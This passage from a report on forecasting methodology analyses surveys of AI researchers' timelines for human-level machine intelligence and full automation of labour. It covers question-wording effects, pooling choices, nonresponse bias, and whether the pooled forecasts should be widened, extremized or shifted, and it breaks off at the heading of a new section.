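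Converting this into years requires the slope of the pooled curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, puts the curve at 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It rises by an average of about 1.9 points a year from 2031 to 2047 and 0.5 points a year from 2047 to 2110. At those rates, an error of 2.4 points would move the 50% date by between one and five years. Two or three years is a reasonable guess, since the slope at 2047 must lie between these two averages.

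Grace and colleagues plot a 95% confidence interval around the pooled curve. They note that it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, not because respondents agreed more. The interval covers only the sampling error in the average opinion.

### Why full automation of labour comes so much later

Taken literally, the definitions give no reason to expect FAOL after HLMI, because machines that can do every task can also do the tasks that make up every occupation. FAOL seems slightly easier to reach, since it requires only that someone could build the machines. Yet in the 2024 survey, the 50% date for FAOL was 56 years later than the 50% date for HLMI, and the gap was wider in every earlier survey.

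Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so a respondent who fears a war or a collapse should give a lower probability for FAOL than for HLMI by any given year. If respondents see a 10% chance of a disruption that rules out full automation for the foreseeable future, FAOL would reach 50% when HLMI reaches 50/0.9, or about 56%. On the 2023 curve, that is at most 12 years after HLMI reaches 50%, compared with an actual gap of 69 years.

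Fear of a disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought the disruption was far more likely. In Adamczewski's calculations, FAOL reaches 50% in 2110, the same year in which HLMI reaches 80%. (His FAOL date differs slightly from the published 2116.) Respondents would therefore have to believe there is about a 38% chance that a disruption blocks automation until after 2110. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the average one probably isn't.

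The order of the questions probably matters more. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, and the 2024 survey did not settle the question.

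A third estimate in the 2023 survey is closer to HLMI than to FAOL. Respondents judged how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until their area reached human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This method treats progress as steady, but 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% said the first.

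### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The gap between the two question forms is smaller but easier to interpret. In 2023, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents asked for years and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities. Both groups were given the same definition, and AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the gap is a framing effect, apart from a few years of sampling error.

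The same pattern appears in the median answers, before any curve fitting or averaging.

| Event and chance | Wait when respondents gave years | Wait when respondents gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL, 10% | 40 years | 50 years |

Combining the two halves of the sample gives the published wait of 24 years. That figure is 7 years too long if the people who gave years were right, and 10 years too short if the people who gave probabilities were right. The true wait could also be shorter or longer than both groups' answers. Mixing the two question forms is a sensible compromise, but AI Impacts has no outcome to check either against.

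The fixed-probabilities answers also allow a rough split of the variance into disagreement between respondents and each person's own uncertainty. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50 years. The answers for the 50% date ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile of respondents to 50 years at the 85th. If waiting times are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, these ranges imply standard deviations of 0.90 for a typical person's uncertainty and 0.95 for disagreement, which makes disagreement slightly more than half of the total variance.

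Disagreement among respondents to AI timeline surveys is a poor guide to the error in their forecasts, as it is for economists' long-range forecasts, because nobody knows the variance of the shocks that would affect all the forecasts at once.

### Pooling the same answers differently

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out how much the published dates depend on the analysts' choices. He combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, used the median instead of the mean to pool them, and replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass exactly through each person's three points.

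| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date in the last row is 26 years later than the usual headline figure, although it uses no new answers. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received far more publicity than the FAOL date, so most readers of news reports saw only the earlier one. He has moderate confidence that combining the two is an improvement. A combined date depends less on the wording of either question if respondents understood both as describing the same event, but otherwise it doesn't forecast any particular event.

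Median pooling gives a more confident forecast than mean pooling, with the probability concentrated in fewer years. If five respondents put the chance of automation by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 32% but the median is only 5%, because the median doesn't depend on how high the top two answers are. If they answer 5%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100% for 2150, the mean is 72% and the median is 95%. For every milestone Adamczewski examined, the median likewise started lower than the mean and ended higher.

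This also explains the strange date of 2843. Some respondents think FAOL very unlikely for centuries, and if they make up a quarter of the sample, the mean probability cannot get much above 75% until their estimates begin to rise. Most respondents were almost certain that FAOL would arrive by 2500, but the doubters kept the mean lower.

Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it largely because the median of the probabilities gives the same curve as the median of the years. The mean of the years is useless here because a few respondents gave such large numbers that the average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

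Statisticians sometimes recommend another rule, the geometric mean of odds, which responds more to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use this rule on the survey, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one decides the result.

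The choice of curve matters least. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it cannot always match three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance after 150 years, where the fitted gamma curve gives 99.98%. Such errors distort individual forecasts badly but hardly change the pooled one.

Adamczewski recommends quoting the dates when the pooled chance reaches 20% and 80%, along with the range of opinion, instead of a single year. His pooled chance reaches 20% in 2048, and the middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for that year. These figures describe the respondents' views much better than "2047" does, but the wider range still includes only the uncertainty and disagreement they expressed.

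### Whether people who work on AI expect too much of it

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who expect AI to advance quickly have more reason to work in the field, and those who think it has stalled may leave. If so, the pooled forecasts of when AI will reach a given milestone are too early.

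AI Impacts cannot test for this bias by comparing respondents with non-respondents, because everyone on its list has chosen to publish research on AI. Comparing respondents with outsiders is more informative but does not by itself show which group is right. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, and the test results were closer to the experts' forecasts. This suggests that insiders' optimism is not always an error, at least in forecasts of written test results a few years ahead.

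There is better evidence that researchers' backgrounds affect their forecasts. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took them in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences, so differences in technical knowledge probably don't explain the whole gap. HLMI can have only one arrival date, so at least one group's average is wrong, and surveying more people from that group would not correct it.

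### Who does not answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey. In 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

A low response rate allows for bias but does not show that there is any. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. Election pollsters have similarly low response rates, but they can adjust their samples using past election results, and AI Impacts has no comparable data.

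Grace's checks make some kinds of bias unlikely. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, so few can have left because they disliked the later questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that AI safety researchers are a small part of the sample.

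Her strongest check concerns the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. The median respondent put it at 5%, as did the median respondent among those who had given little or no thought to the effects of such machines. This is good evidence that the 5% figure did not result from worried researchers being more likely to reply. It is much weaker evidence about timelines, because someone can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it.

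Two of the checks compare response rates between groups. Women responded at about 66% of the base rate, but they make up only around a tenth of the researchers and differed mainly in expecting less extreme outcomes. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the base rate and expected HLMI earlier, so their lower response rate makes the pooled date slightly too late.

That error is probably small. Suppose that half of the invited researchers studied in Asia and that they would give HLMI by 2047 a chance 15 points higher than the others would. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, they would make up 42% of respondents instead of 50%. Correcting this would raise the pooled chance by 1.2 points and move the 50% date a year or two earlier.

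A difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents that is unrelated to gender or education could matter more. If the 85% who did not reply in 2023 would have put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 40% on average, the figure for everyone invited would be 41.5% instead of 50%. The 50% date could then be up to 18 years later. Nobody has evidence of a gap that large, but none of the published checks on timelines rules it out. AI Impacts could learn more by offering some non-respondents much more than $50, as Grace suggests, and comparing their answers with those of the other respondents.

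She also found a little evidence that some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers are far too few to estimate a bias, but they suggest one plausible cause.

### Researchers at frontier companies

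The survey also misses researchers who no longer publish. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably has too few respondents from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it draws on.

These researchers see systems before the public does and may therefore expect HLMI sooner. Portfolio also reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expects far less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do. But company leaders have a commercial reason to promise rapid progress, and their staff may share their enthusiasm, so earlier dates from them would not necessarily be more accurate.

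Even if the survey missed such people entirely, the average would change only a little. Suppose they should make up a tenth of the sample and put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%. Including them would raise the pooled chance from 50% to 54%, which would bring the 50% date forward by only a few years. If they do know more than everyone else, their views deserve extra weight, which a survey that counts every published author equally does not give them.

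### The same evidence and the same news

Respondents who have never met still read the same papers and follow the same product launches. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and prominent researchers signed two widely reported letters about AI safety. The pooled forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier. Even respondents who gave probabilities, the question form that produces later dates, expected a shorter wait in 2023 than the pooled sample had expected in 2022.

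Researchers should change their minds when they see important new evidence. When many of them respond to it in the same way, their errors are likely to be correlated, even though the shared response is not in itself a bias. If chatbots turn out to be a poor guide to when machines can do physical work, thousands of forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

Surveying different experts does not remove shared bias either. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 and found that experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machines. ESPAI respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave a median 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within 30 years of HLMI. The two surveys broadly agree, but people who had absorbed the same arguments about what follows human-level AI would agree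 even if those arguments were wrong.

Grace does not claim that the forecasts are highly reliable. She points out that individual answers differ so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, but that the spread of answers doesn't show whether the pooled judgement is good. She defends the survey on the grounds that governments have to act on some view of the future, and that the estimates of many well-informed people are often better than unstated guesses. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it gives no reason to think that the respondents' errors cancel.

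### Wording in other surveys

Other surveys cover different events, so their dates are hard to compare with ESPAI's. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years.

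Those answers look far more optimistic than a 50% date of 2042, but the poll's definition excludes physical work and requires a wide range of tasks rather than every task, and the poll was taken almost two years after the last ESPAI survey. It also had only 103 respondents, so it is weak evidence that researchers in general have moved their dates.

A study of extinction risk found an extreme framing effect. Researchers gave one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in percentages. Grace replies that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that a person who means 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Both points are fair, but neither shows which wording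 gives more accurate answers.

LEAP's forecast was that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. The original version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post, presented this vote share as the chance of rapid progress. The institute later corrected both the post and the full report.

The two readings can imply very different chances of rapid progress. If every panelist is sure that events will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the average forecast is 23%, although nobody expects that scenario to win. If every panelist instead sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, the average is also 23%. Readers cannot tell from the published figure which case applies.

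### What the earlier dates show

Over eight years, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. As with election forecasts, an outsider should not be able to predict whether good forecasters will next raise or lower the chance of HLMI by a given year. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates would suggest that forecasters react too slowly to new evidence and that today's dates are still too late.

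The 50% date should move later as long as HLMI fails to arrive. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If 2027 passes without it and they learn nothing else, they should rule out that 10% and rescale the rest. Their new 50% date would be the year when the old curve reached 55%, several years after 2047. Steadily earlier dates are therefore a little more surprising than they look.

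But four surveys give only three revisions. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four. The first revision was only two years, well within the two surveys' sampling error, and the most recent, at five years, is not much larger than sampling error could produce. Most of the total change came between 2022 and 2023, when all the respondents were reacting to the same advances in language models.

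FAOL does not show the same steady trend. Its 50% date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 66 years earlier by 2024. The median answer to the direct question did fall, however. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave FAOL a 50% chance within 100 years. By 2023, the median had fallen to 70 years.

Changes in the sample also complicate the comparison. The venues added in 2023 do not seem to explain that year's shift, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published at those venues held similar opinions to those who published at the original two. But each survey also samples a new set of authors. If recent progress drew people with short timelines into the field, the pooled date would move earlier even if no individual had changed their mind.

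Surveying the same people over time would help distinguish changes in their views from changes in who responds. Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP partly for this purpose, with monthly surveys of a continuing panel. Its members will still react to the same news, so if a hundred panelists all move their dates after one product launch, that is closer to one independent revision than to a hundred.

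## Whether AI timeline surveys should be widened, shifted or left alone

Forecasters widen the interval around a polling average because the conventional interval is several times too narrow. The pooled forecast from a survey of AI timelines is already very wide, so allowing for shared error widens it much less. Shifting the forecast could move its dates by a decade or more, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour moving them earlier or later.

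### What the pooled curve already includes

The 95% confidence interval around ESPAI's pooled HLMI curve covers only sampling error. Reading it as the range in which HLMI will probably arrive is the same mistake as trusting an interval of ±0.8 points around an average of 20 polls. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual respondents' curves would cover almost the entire plot.

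The curve itself is much wider, because it combines each respondent's stated uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. It does not include any error that all respondents share and have not allowed for in their stated uncertainty.

### A calculation with the 2023 survey

The following calculation is this report's own, and the size of the shared error is an assumption. It uses the 2023 survey because several points on its curve are available. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 4 and 24 years after the survey.

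A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time is normal, fits these two points. The 10% point of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the median, so the standard deviation on the log scale is:

ln(24/4) / 1.28 = 1.40

The fitted curve reaches 20% in 2030 and 80% in 2101, reasonably close to the published dates of 2031 and 2110.

On a log scale, errors multiply the waiting time instead of adding years to it. A shared error with a standard deviation of 0.7 means that the whole panel's waiting times are typically too long or too short by a factor of about two, since e^0.7 is 2.0. If this error is independent of everything already in the curve and centred on zero, the variances add:

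new standard deviation = √(1.40² + 0.7²) = 1.57

new 10% point = 24 × exp(−1.28 × 1.57) = 3.2 years

The 10% point therefore moves from 4 years to 3.2, and the median stays at 24. If the analyst instead halves the median and leaves the width alone, the 10% point falls to 2 years.

| Change to the curve | Log standard deviation | 10% point (years) | Median (years) | 90% point (years) | Chance within 10 years |
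|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 4.0 | 24 | 144 | 27% |
| Add shared error of 0.35 | 1.44 | 3.8 | 24 | 153 | 27% |
| Add shared error of 0.7 | 1.57 | 3.2 | 24 | 178 | 29% |
| Add shared error of 1.0 | 1.72 | 2.6 | 24 | 218 | 31% |
| Add shared error of 1.4 | 1.98 | 1.9 | 24 | 304 | 33% |
| Halve the median | 1.40 | 2.0 | 12 | 72 | 45% |
| Double the median | 1.40 | 8.0 | 48 | 289 | 13% |

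A shared error of a factor of two makes the curve only 12% wider, because variances add and the curve already had a variance of 1.96. To bring the 10% point down to 2 years by widening alone, the analyst would need a shared error of about 1.34, or a typical factor of almost four.

Widening matters more in the tails. A shared error of 0.7 raises the chance of HLMI within one year from 1.2% to 2.1%, and the chance that it takes more than a century from 15% to 18%. The first change might matter to someone preparing for a sudden arrival. The chance of HLMI within ten years rises only from 27% to 29%, which would hardly affect someone's choice of a research programme for that period.

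Widening also matters more when the original forecast is narrow. Adamczewski's combined curve, which pools by the median, reaches 20% after 25 years and 50% after 50. Its lower half has a log standard deviation of about 0.82, and its 10% point is around 2040. Adding a shared error with a log standard deviation of 0.7 moves that point to about 2035.

Leaving out shared error does the most damage when an analyst reports 2047 with only a sampling interval of ±2.5 years, which is also the case most like an election poll. Adding the same shared error widens that interval to roughly 2029–2118, and even this doesn't account for the uncertainty that respondents themselves stated.

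### Disagreement already does some of the widening

As with the economic forecasters' pooled probabilities, the curve can even be too wide if the respondents have stated their own uncertainty correctly.

Among respondents who gave years for HLMI, the typical person's forecast had a log standard deviation of about 0.90. Among those who gave probabilities, the median answers in Adamczewski's tables were 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40, which implies a log standard deviation of about 1.1. The pooled curve has a log standard deviation of 1.40, so it is 1.3 to 1.6 times as wide as a typical respondent's forecast.

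That extra width leaves room for a shared error of √(1.40² − 1.08²) to √(1.40² − 0.90²), or 0.89 to 1.07. The whole panel could typically be wrong by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9, beyond the uncertainty it stated, before the curve became too narrow. Adding another 0.7 is cautious.

But the respondents are probably overconfident, so the cautious choice may be right. In Adamczewski's analysis, the top quarter of respondents put the chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2103 at essentially 100%. It's hard to see what evidence could justify that. Multiplying a typical respondent's standard deviation of 0.90 by 1.9, the factor from the record of physical measurements, would give 1.7, compared with 1.40 for the pooled curve. The 10% point would then be 2.7 years.

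### Estimating shared error without an outcome

Several kinds of indirect evidence suggest how large the shared error in HLMI forecasts might be. The estimates below are again rough and use the log scale, where 0.7 means a factor of two.

| Evidence | Suggested size | What it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two question forms | 0.35 | The right answer is midway between them | Misses any error common to both forms |
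| Gap between HLMI and FAOL | 0.68 | Both questions describe the same event | Respondents may have understood them differently |
| Revisions from 2016 to 2024 | 0.70 | Future revisions will be about as large | One period of news caused most of the change |
| Misses on AI tests | 0.68, towards earlier dates | Errors about tests carry over to all work | Few independent tests and little robotics |
| Ten-year energy projections | 0.15–0.97 | Errors in AI dates resemble errors in energy quantities | The answer depends on the quantity chosen |

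The two question forms gave waits of 17 and 34 years, a gap of 0.69 in natural logs, so each half of the sample is 0.35 from the midpoint. The waits of 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 years for full automation of labor (FAOL) are 1.35 apart, or 0.68 either side of the midpoint. But the published HLMI curve already includes the difference between the two question forms as disagreement, so adding it again would count part of it twice.

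An analyst using the revisions first has to allow for the passage of time. If opinion had not changed, the 2023 survey's 24-year wait would have become 23 years in 2024, but the 2024 survey gave 18, a revision of 0.25 on the log scale. The revisions for 2016–2022 and 2022–2023 were 0.05 and 0.41, which brings the total to 0.70. The pooled 2016 forecast was therefore off by a factor of two, as judged by the 2024 respondents. Its true error could be larger, because more revisions may follow, or smaller, if researchers overreacted to chatbots. An error that persists through every survey does not appear in the revisions.

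The misses on AI tests suggest the direction of the experts' bias as well as its size. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, results exceeded the AI experts' central forecasts by an average of 0.75 of the experts' own standard deviations. If HLMI forecasts are wrong by the same number of standard deviations, and a typical respondent's standard deviation is 0.90, the correction is 0.68 and the median wait falls from 24 years to 12, the halved median shown in the table of corrections. But if the analyst allows for a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, the 95% interval for the experts' bias runs from −0.8 to 2.3 standard deviations, so the corrected wait could be anywhere from 49 years to 3.

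Energy projections can be checked against many actual outcomes. For the ten-year projections that Kaack and colleagues studied, the errors imply log standard deviations of about 0.15 for oil production and 0.97 for oil prices. Whether widening the AI forecast is worthwhile depends on which of these numbers is used, and the energy data give no basis for deciding which is the better match. The energy errors are also in amounts, while AI timeline surveys forecast dates. If wind costs fall faster than experts predict, they reach any given level sooner, but how much sooner depends on how steeply they were falling.

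Several of these estimates are close to 0.7, so 0.7 is a reasonable assumption. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods measure different things and most depend on an arbitrary choice, such as taking half of a gap.

### How climate scientists widened the range of their models

Climate scientists face a similar problem. They can easily calculate the spread between projections from dozens of global climate models, but the models share components and may share errors.

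The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, dealt with this in its Fifth Assessment. Its chapter *Long-term Climate Change* explains that modelling groups volunteer their results, so the sample of possible futures is neither systematic nor comprehensive, and that all the models share some inadequacies. It also warns that agreement between models is not enough on its own to justify confidence.

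The IPCC's range for global temperature ran from 1.64 standard deviations below the mean of the models to 1.64 above it. This range would contain 90% of outcomes in a normal distribution, but the IPCC called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%. In a middle scenario for greenhouse gases, for example, the likely warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 was 1.1°C to 2.6°C.

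If the probability is exactly 66% and the distribution is normal, the true standard deviation is about 1.7 times that of the models, and the 90% range is about 0.6°C to 3.1°C. Because "likely" means *at least* 66%, the implied widening is at most a factor of about 1.7.

The comparable figure for HLMI is the width of the pooled curve divided by the width due to disagreement alone. Among respondents who gave years, disagreement had a log standard deviation of about 0.95. The pooled curve is already 1.5 times as wide as that, and adding a shared error of 0.7 makes it 1.6 times as wide. ESPAI's curve therefore already has most of the extra width that the IPCC's judgement would imply, because respondents state their own uncertainty, whereas a single climate model run includes no estimate of its uncertainty.

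The IPCC's chapter also sets out two ways to interpret a group of models, and the choice between them explains much of the difference between polls and timeline surveys:

- If the models are scattered independently around the truth, their average becomes more reliable as their number grows. This is the usual assumption behind a polling average.
- If the truth is like one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the uncertainty equals their spread, however many there are. The IPCC's reports have generally taken this view.

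A pooled timeline curve fits the second interpretation because it treats the actual date as a draw from a randomly chosen respondent's distribution. Surveying another thousand people therefore doesn't narrow the curve. Neither interpretation allows for a truth that lies outside the whole group, so the IPCC still had to apply judgement. Researchers disagreed about how much judgement was needed. The chapter cites work showing that the models' spread was well calibrated for some large-scale quantities, and other work arguing that the spread leaves out the extremes.

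Some climate researchers estimate the error that climate models share by treating each model in turn as the real climate and measuring how far the others are from it. An analyst could do the same with survey respondents, but the result would only be another measure of their disagreement.

The IPCC expected warming in 2016–2035 to be somewhat lower than the models' range suggested, but it did not apply the same correction to later decades because it could not quantify how the relevant factors would affect them. AI forecasting is similar, since forecasts of test results a year or two ahead have been scored against outcomes, but forecasts of HLMI have not.

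The Sixth Assessment, published in 2021, replaced this approach for global temperature. It combined the newer models with observed warming and a separate assessment of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The IPCC could then call its 5–95% range "very likely", or at least 90% probable, because it had used observations to correct the models directly instead of lowering its confidence in them by judgement. HLMI has no comparable series of observations, because nobody knows how far any measured quantity has to rise before machines can do every task.

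### The case for making the forecast more confident

Some forecasting researchers recommend the opposite of widening. They find that a pooled probability is often too cautious and becomes more accurate when they move it away from 50%, which is known as extremizing. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

new probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

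where p is the pooled probability. This is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. If a is 2.5, a pooled probability of 60% has odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 1.5^2.5, or 2.76 to 1. The new probability is 73%.

Their main argument is that each forecaster knows she lacks some of the relevant evidence, so she moves her estimate towards 50%. If everyone says 60% for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons would be much more confident than 60%. A second problem affects the mean but not the median. When the right answer is 99%, errors can lower a forecast by a lot but raise it by at most one point, so the mean ends up too close to 50%.

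Baron and colleagues tested the formula on two-option questions about international events, using a contest with almost 2,000 forecasters. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

| Forecasters and method | Best value of a | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
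| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These are large improvements, although the researchers chose each a to fit the same questions they used to measure the improvements. Experts needed less extremizing, presumably because they already had more of the available information. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used data from more than 1,300 experts to develop a related method in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. The method averages the forecasters' log odds and then multiplies the average by a.

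For a timeline, extremizing makes the curve steeper around its median. The table compares it with widening, starting from the published 2023 dates.

| HLMI by | Published chance | With shared error of 0.7 | Extremized, a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 13% | 0.4% |
| 2031 | 20% | 23% | 3% |
| 2047 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2110 | 80% | 77% | 97% |

Widening by 0.7 has almost the same effect here as using the extremizing formula with an a of 0.88. Widening and extremizing are therefore opposite settings of one parameter, a, and its value has to come from evidence. Baron and colleagues also report cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cautions that a gives the analyst an extra degree of freedom.

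### When extremizing is right

Extremizing works if the forecasters are individually well calibrated and hold different information. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is then always too cautious. The proof covers numbers such as economic growth as well as probabilities. It assumes that all forecasters make the best use of their information, which rules out a shared bias.

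Shared information weakens the case even if everyone is well calibrated. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with loans. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a new borrower will default. Each starts at 50% and looks at the records of two similar borrowers. The first finds two defaults and says 75%, the second finds one and says 50%, and their average is 62.5%.

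If the experts looked at four different records, three of the four borrowers defaulted, and the right estimate is 67%. This is further from 50% than the average, so extremizing helps. If they had one record in common, it must have been a default, because the first expert saw only defaults. That leaves three different records with two defaults, so the right estimate is 60%, and the average is already slightly too extreme.

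The method in that paper gives each of k interchangeable experts a weight of 1/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between what they know. The weights add up to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], the formula for the effective number. With 1,000 experts and a correlation of 0.2, the total is about 5, and the analyst has good reason to extremize. As the correlation approaches 1, the total falls to 1 and the reason to extremize disappears. Lichtendahl and colleagues got promising results when they tested their method on over a million real loans and on used-car purchases, but they were combining computer models' forecasts of frequent events.

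The direction of extremizing also depends on the base rate. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the analyst should raise the forecast, whereas moving it away from 50% would lower it.

HLMI has no base rate, so the analyst has to choose a starting probability, and that choice can make the corrected near-term forecast much lower or much higher. Suppose a is 1.5 and the pooled chance of HLMI within four years is 10%. Moving the odds away from 50% by this factor lowers the forecast to 3.6%. If the analyst instead thinks the chance was 2% before considering the experts' evidence, moving the odds away from 2% by the same factor raises the forecast to 21%.

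AI researchers have some private information, especially about their own subfields, so a little extremizing might be justified in principle. But they share much of their evidence, and they can't all be well calibrated, since a change in question wording alone doubled the forecast wait for HLMI. Extremizing is therefore a poor choice for ESPAI, and it would be reckless to use a factor of 2.5, which was fitted to short-run political questions.

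A better argument for using the median is that a minority who expect HLMI very soon account for much of the early part of the mean curve. Among respondents asked for probabilities, the mean chance of HLMI within 10 years was 18%, and the median was 10%. An analyst should prefer the median if they think those answers are mostly noise, but keep the mean if they think the minority may know something. The log-odds method of Satopää and colleagues does not settle the choice, because it breaks down on ESPAI's many extreme answers. Adamczewski tried limiting those answers and found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like a log-odds average with answers limited to between 10% and 90%.

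### Shifting the dates earlier or later

One reason to shift the dates earlier is that broad expert panels have tended to underestimate language models' test scores, and the 50% date for HLMI has moved earlier in every survey since 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, adds that prediction markets and models of computing power have also moved earlier, and their central estimates are now in the 2030s. It argues that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But the methods are not very independent, because the people who use them have all seen the same advances.

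A possible speed-up in AI research is another reason to shift the forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. The survey doesn't show whether respondents fully accounted for this possibility in their HLMI dates. If they didn't, those dates are too late.

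The case for later dates is older. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) argues that forecasts of human-level AI lean early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and because people are more likely to publish exciting predictions. It estimates that choosing forecasters from an optimistic population moves the median about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary statements instead of surveys moves it by less than a decade. It dismisses some other suspected biases, including a tendency to predict that a technology will arrive just before one's own death.

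AI Impacts last updated that page in 2020, before the language-model surprises. The two-decade figure is also a judgement rather than a measurement. ESPAI avoids the bias of voluntary statements, but people who choose to work on AI may still be optimistic about it. Those who expect slower progress can also point to the delays in robotics.

Adding 20 years to the 2023 median would turn a 24-year wait into 44 years. On the log scale, this is a shift of 0.61 towards later dates, while the experts' misses on AI tests suggest a shift of 0.68 towards earlier ones. Applying both would leave the median wait at about 22 years. Neither number is reliable enough for the near-cancellation to mean much, but an analyst who considered only one kind of evidence could easily justify a large correction in either direction.

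An analyst who finds the case for earlier dates more persuasive can make a partial shift. If she gives equal weight to the original curve and to one with half the median, the pooled 50% point is 17 years and the 10% point is 2.7 years. This seems more defensible than halving every date, because it allows that the original survey may be right.

Without such a view, it is best to leave the centre where it is and show how the results change if every waiting time is halved or doubled. The chance of HLMI within ten years of the 2023 survey is 27% as surveyed, 45% if waiting times are halved and 13% if they are doubled. Readers learn far more about the effect of shared error from that range than from widening, which changes the chance from 27% to 29%.

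### Giving the surveys less weight

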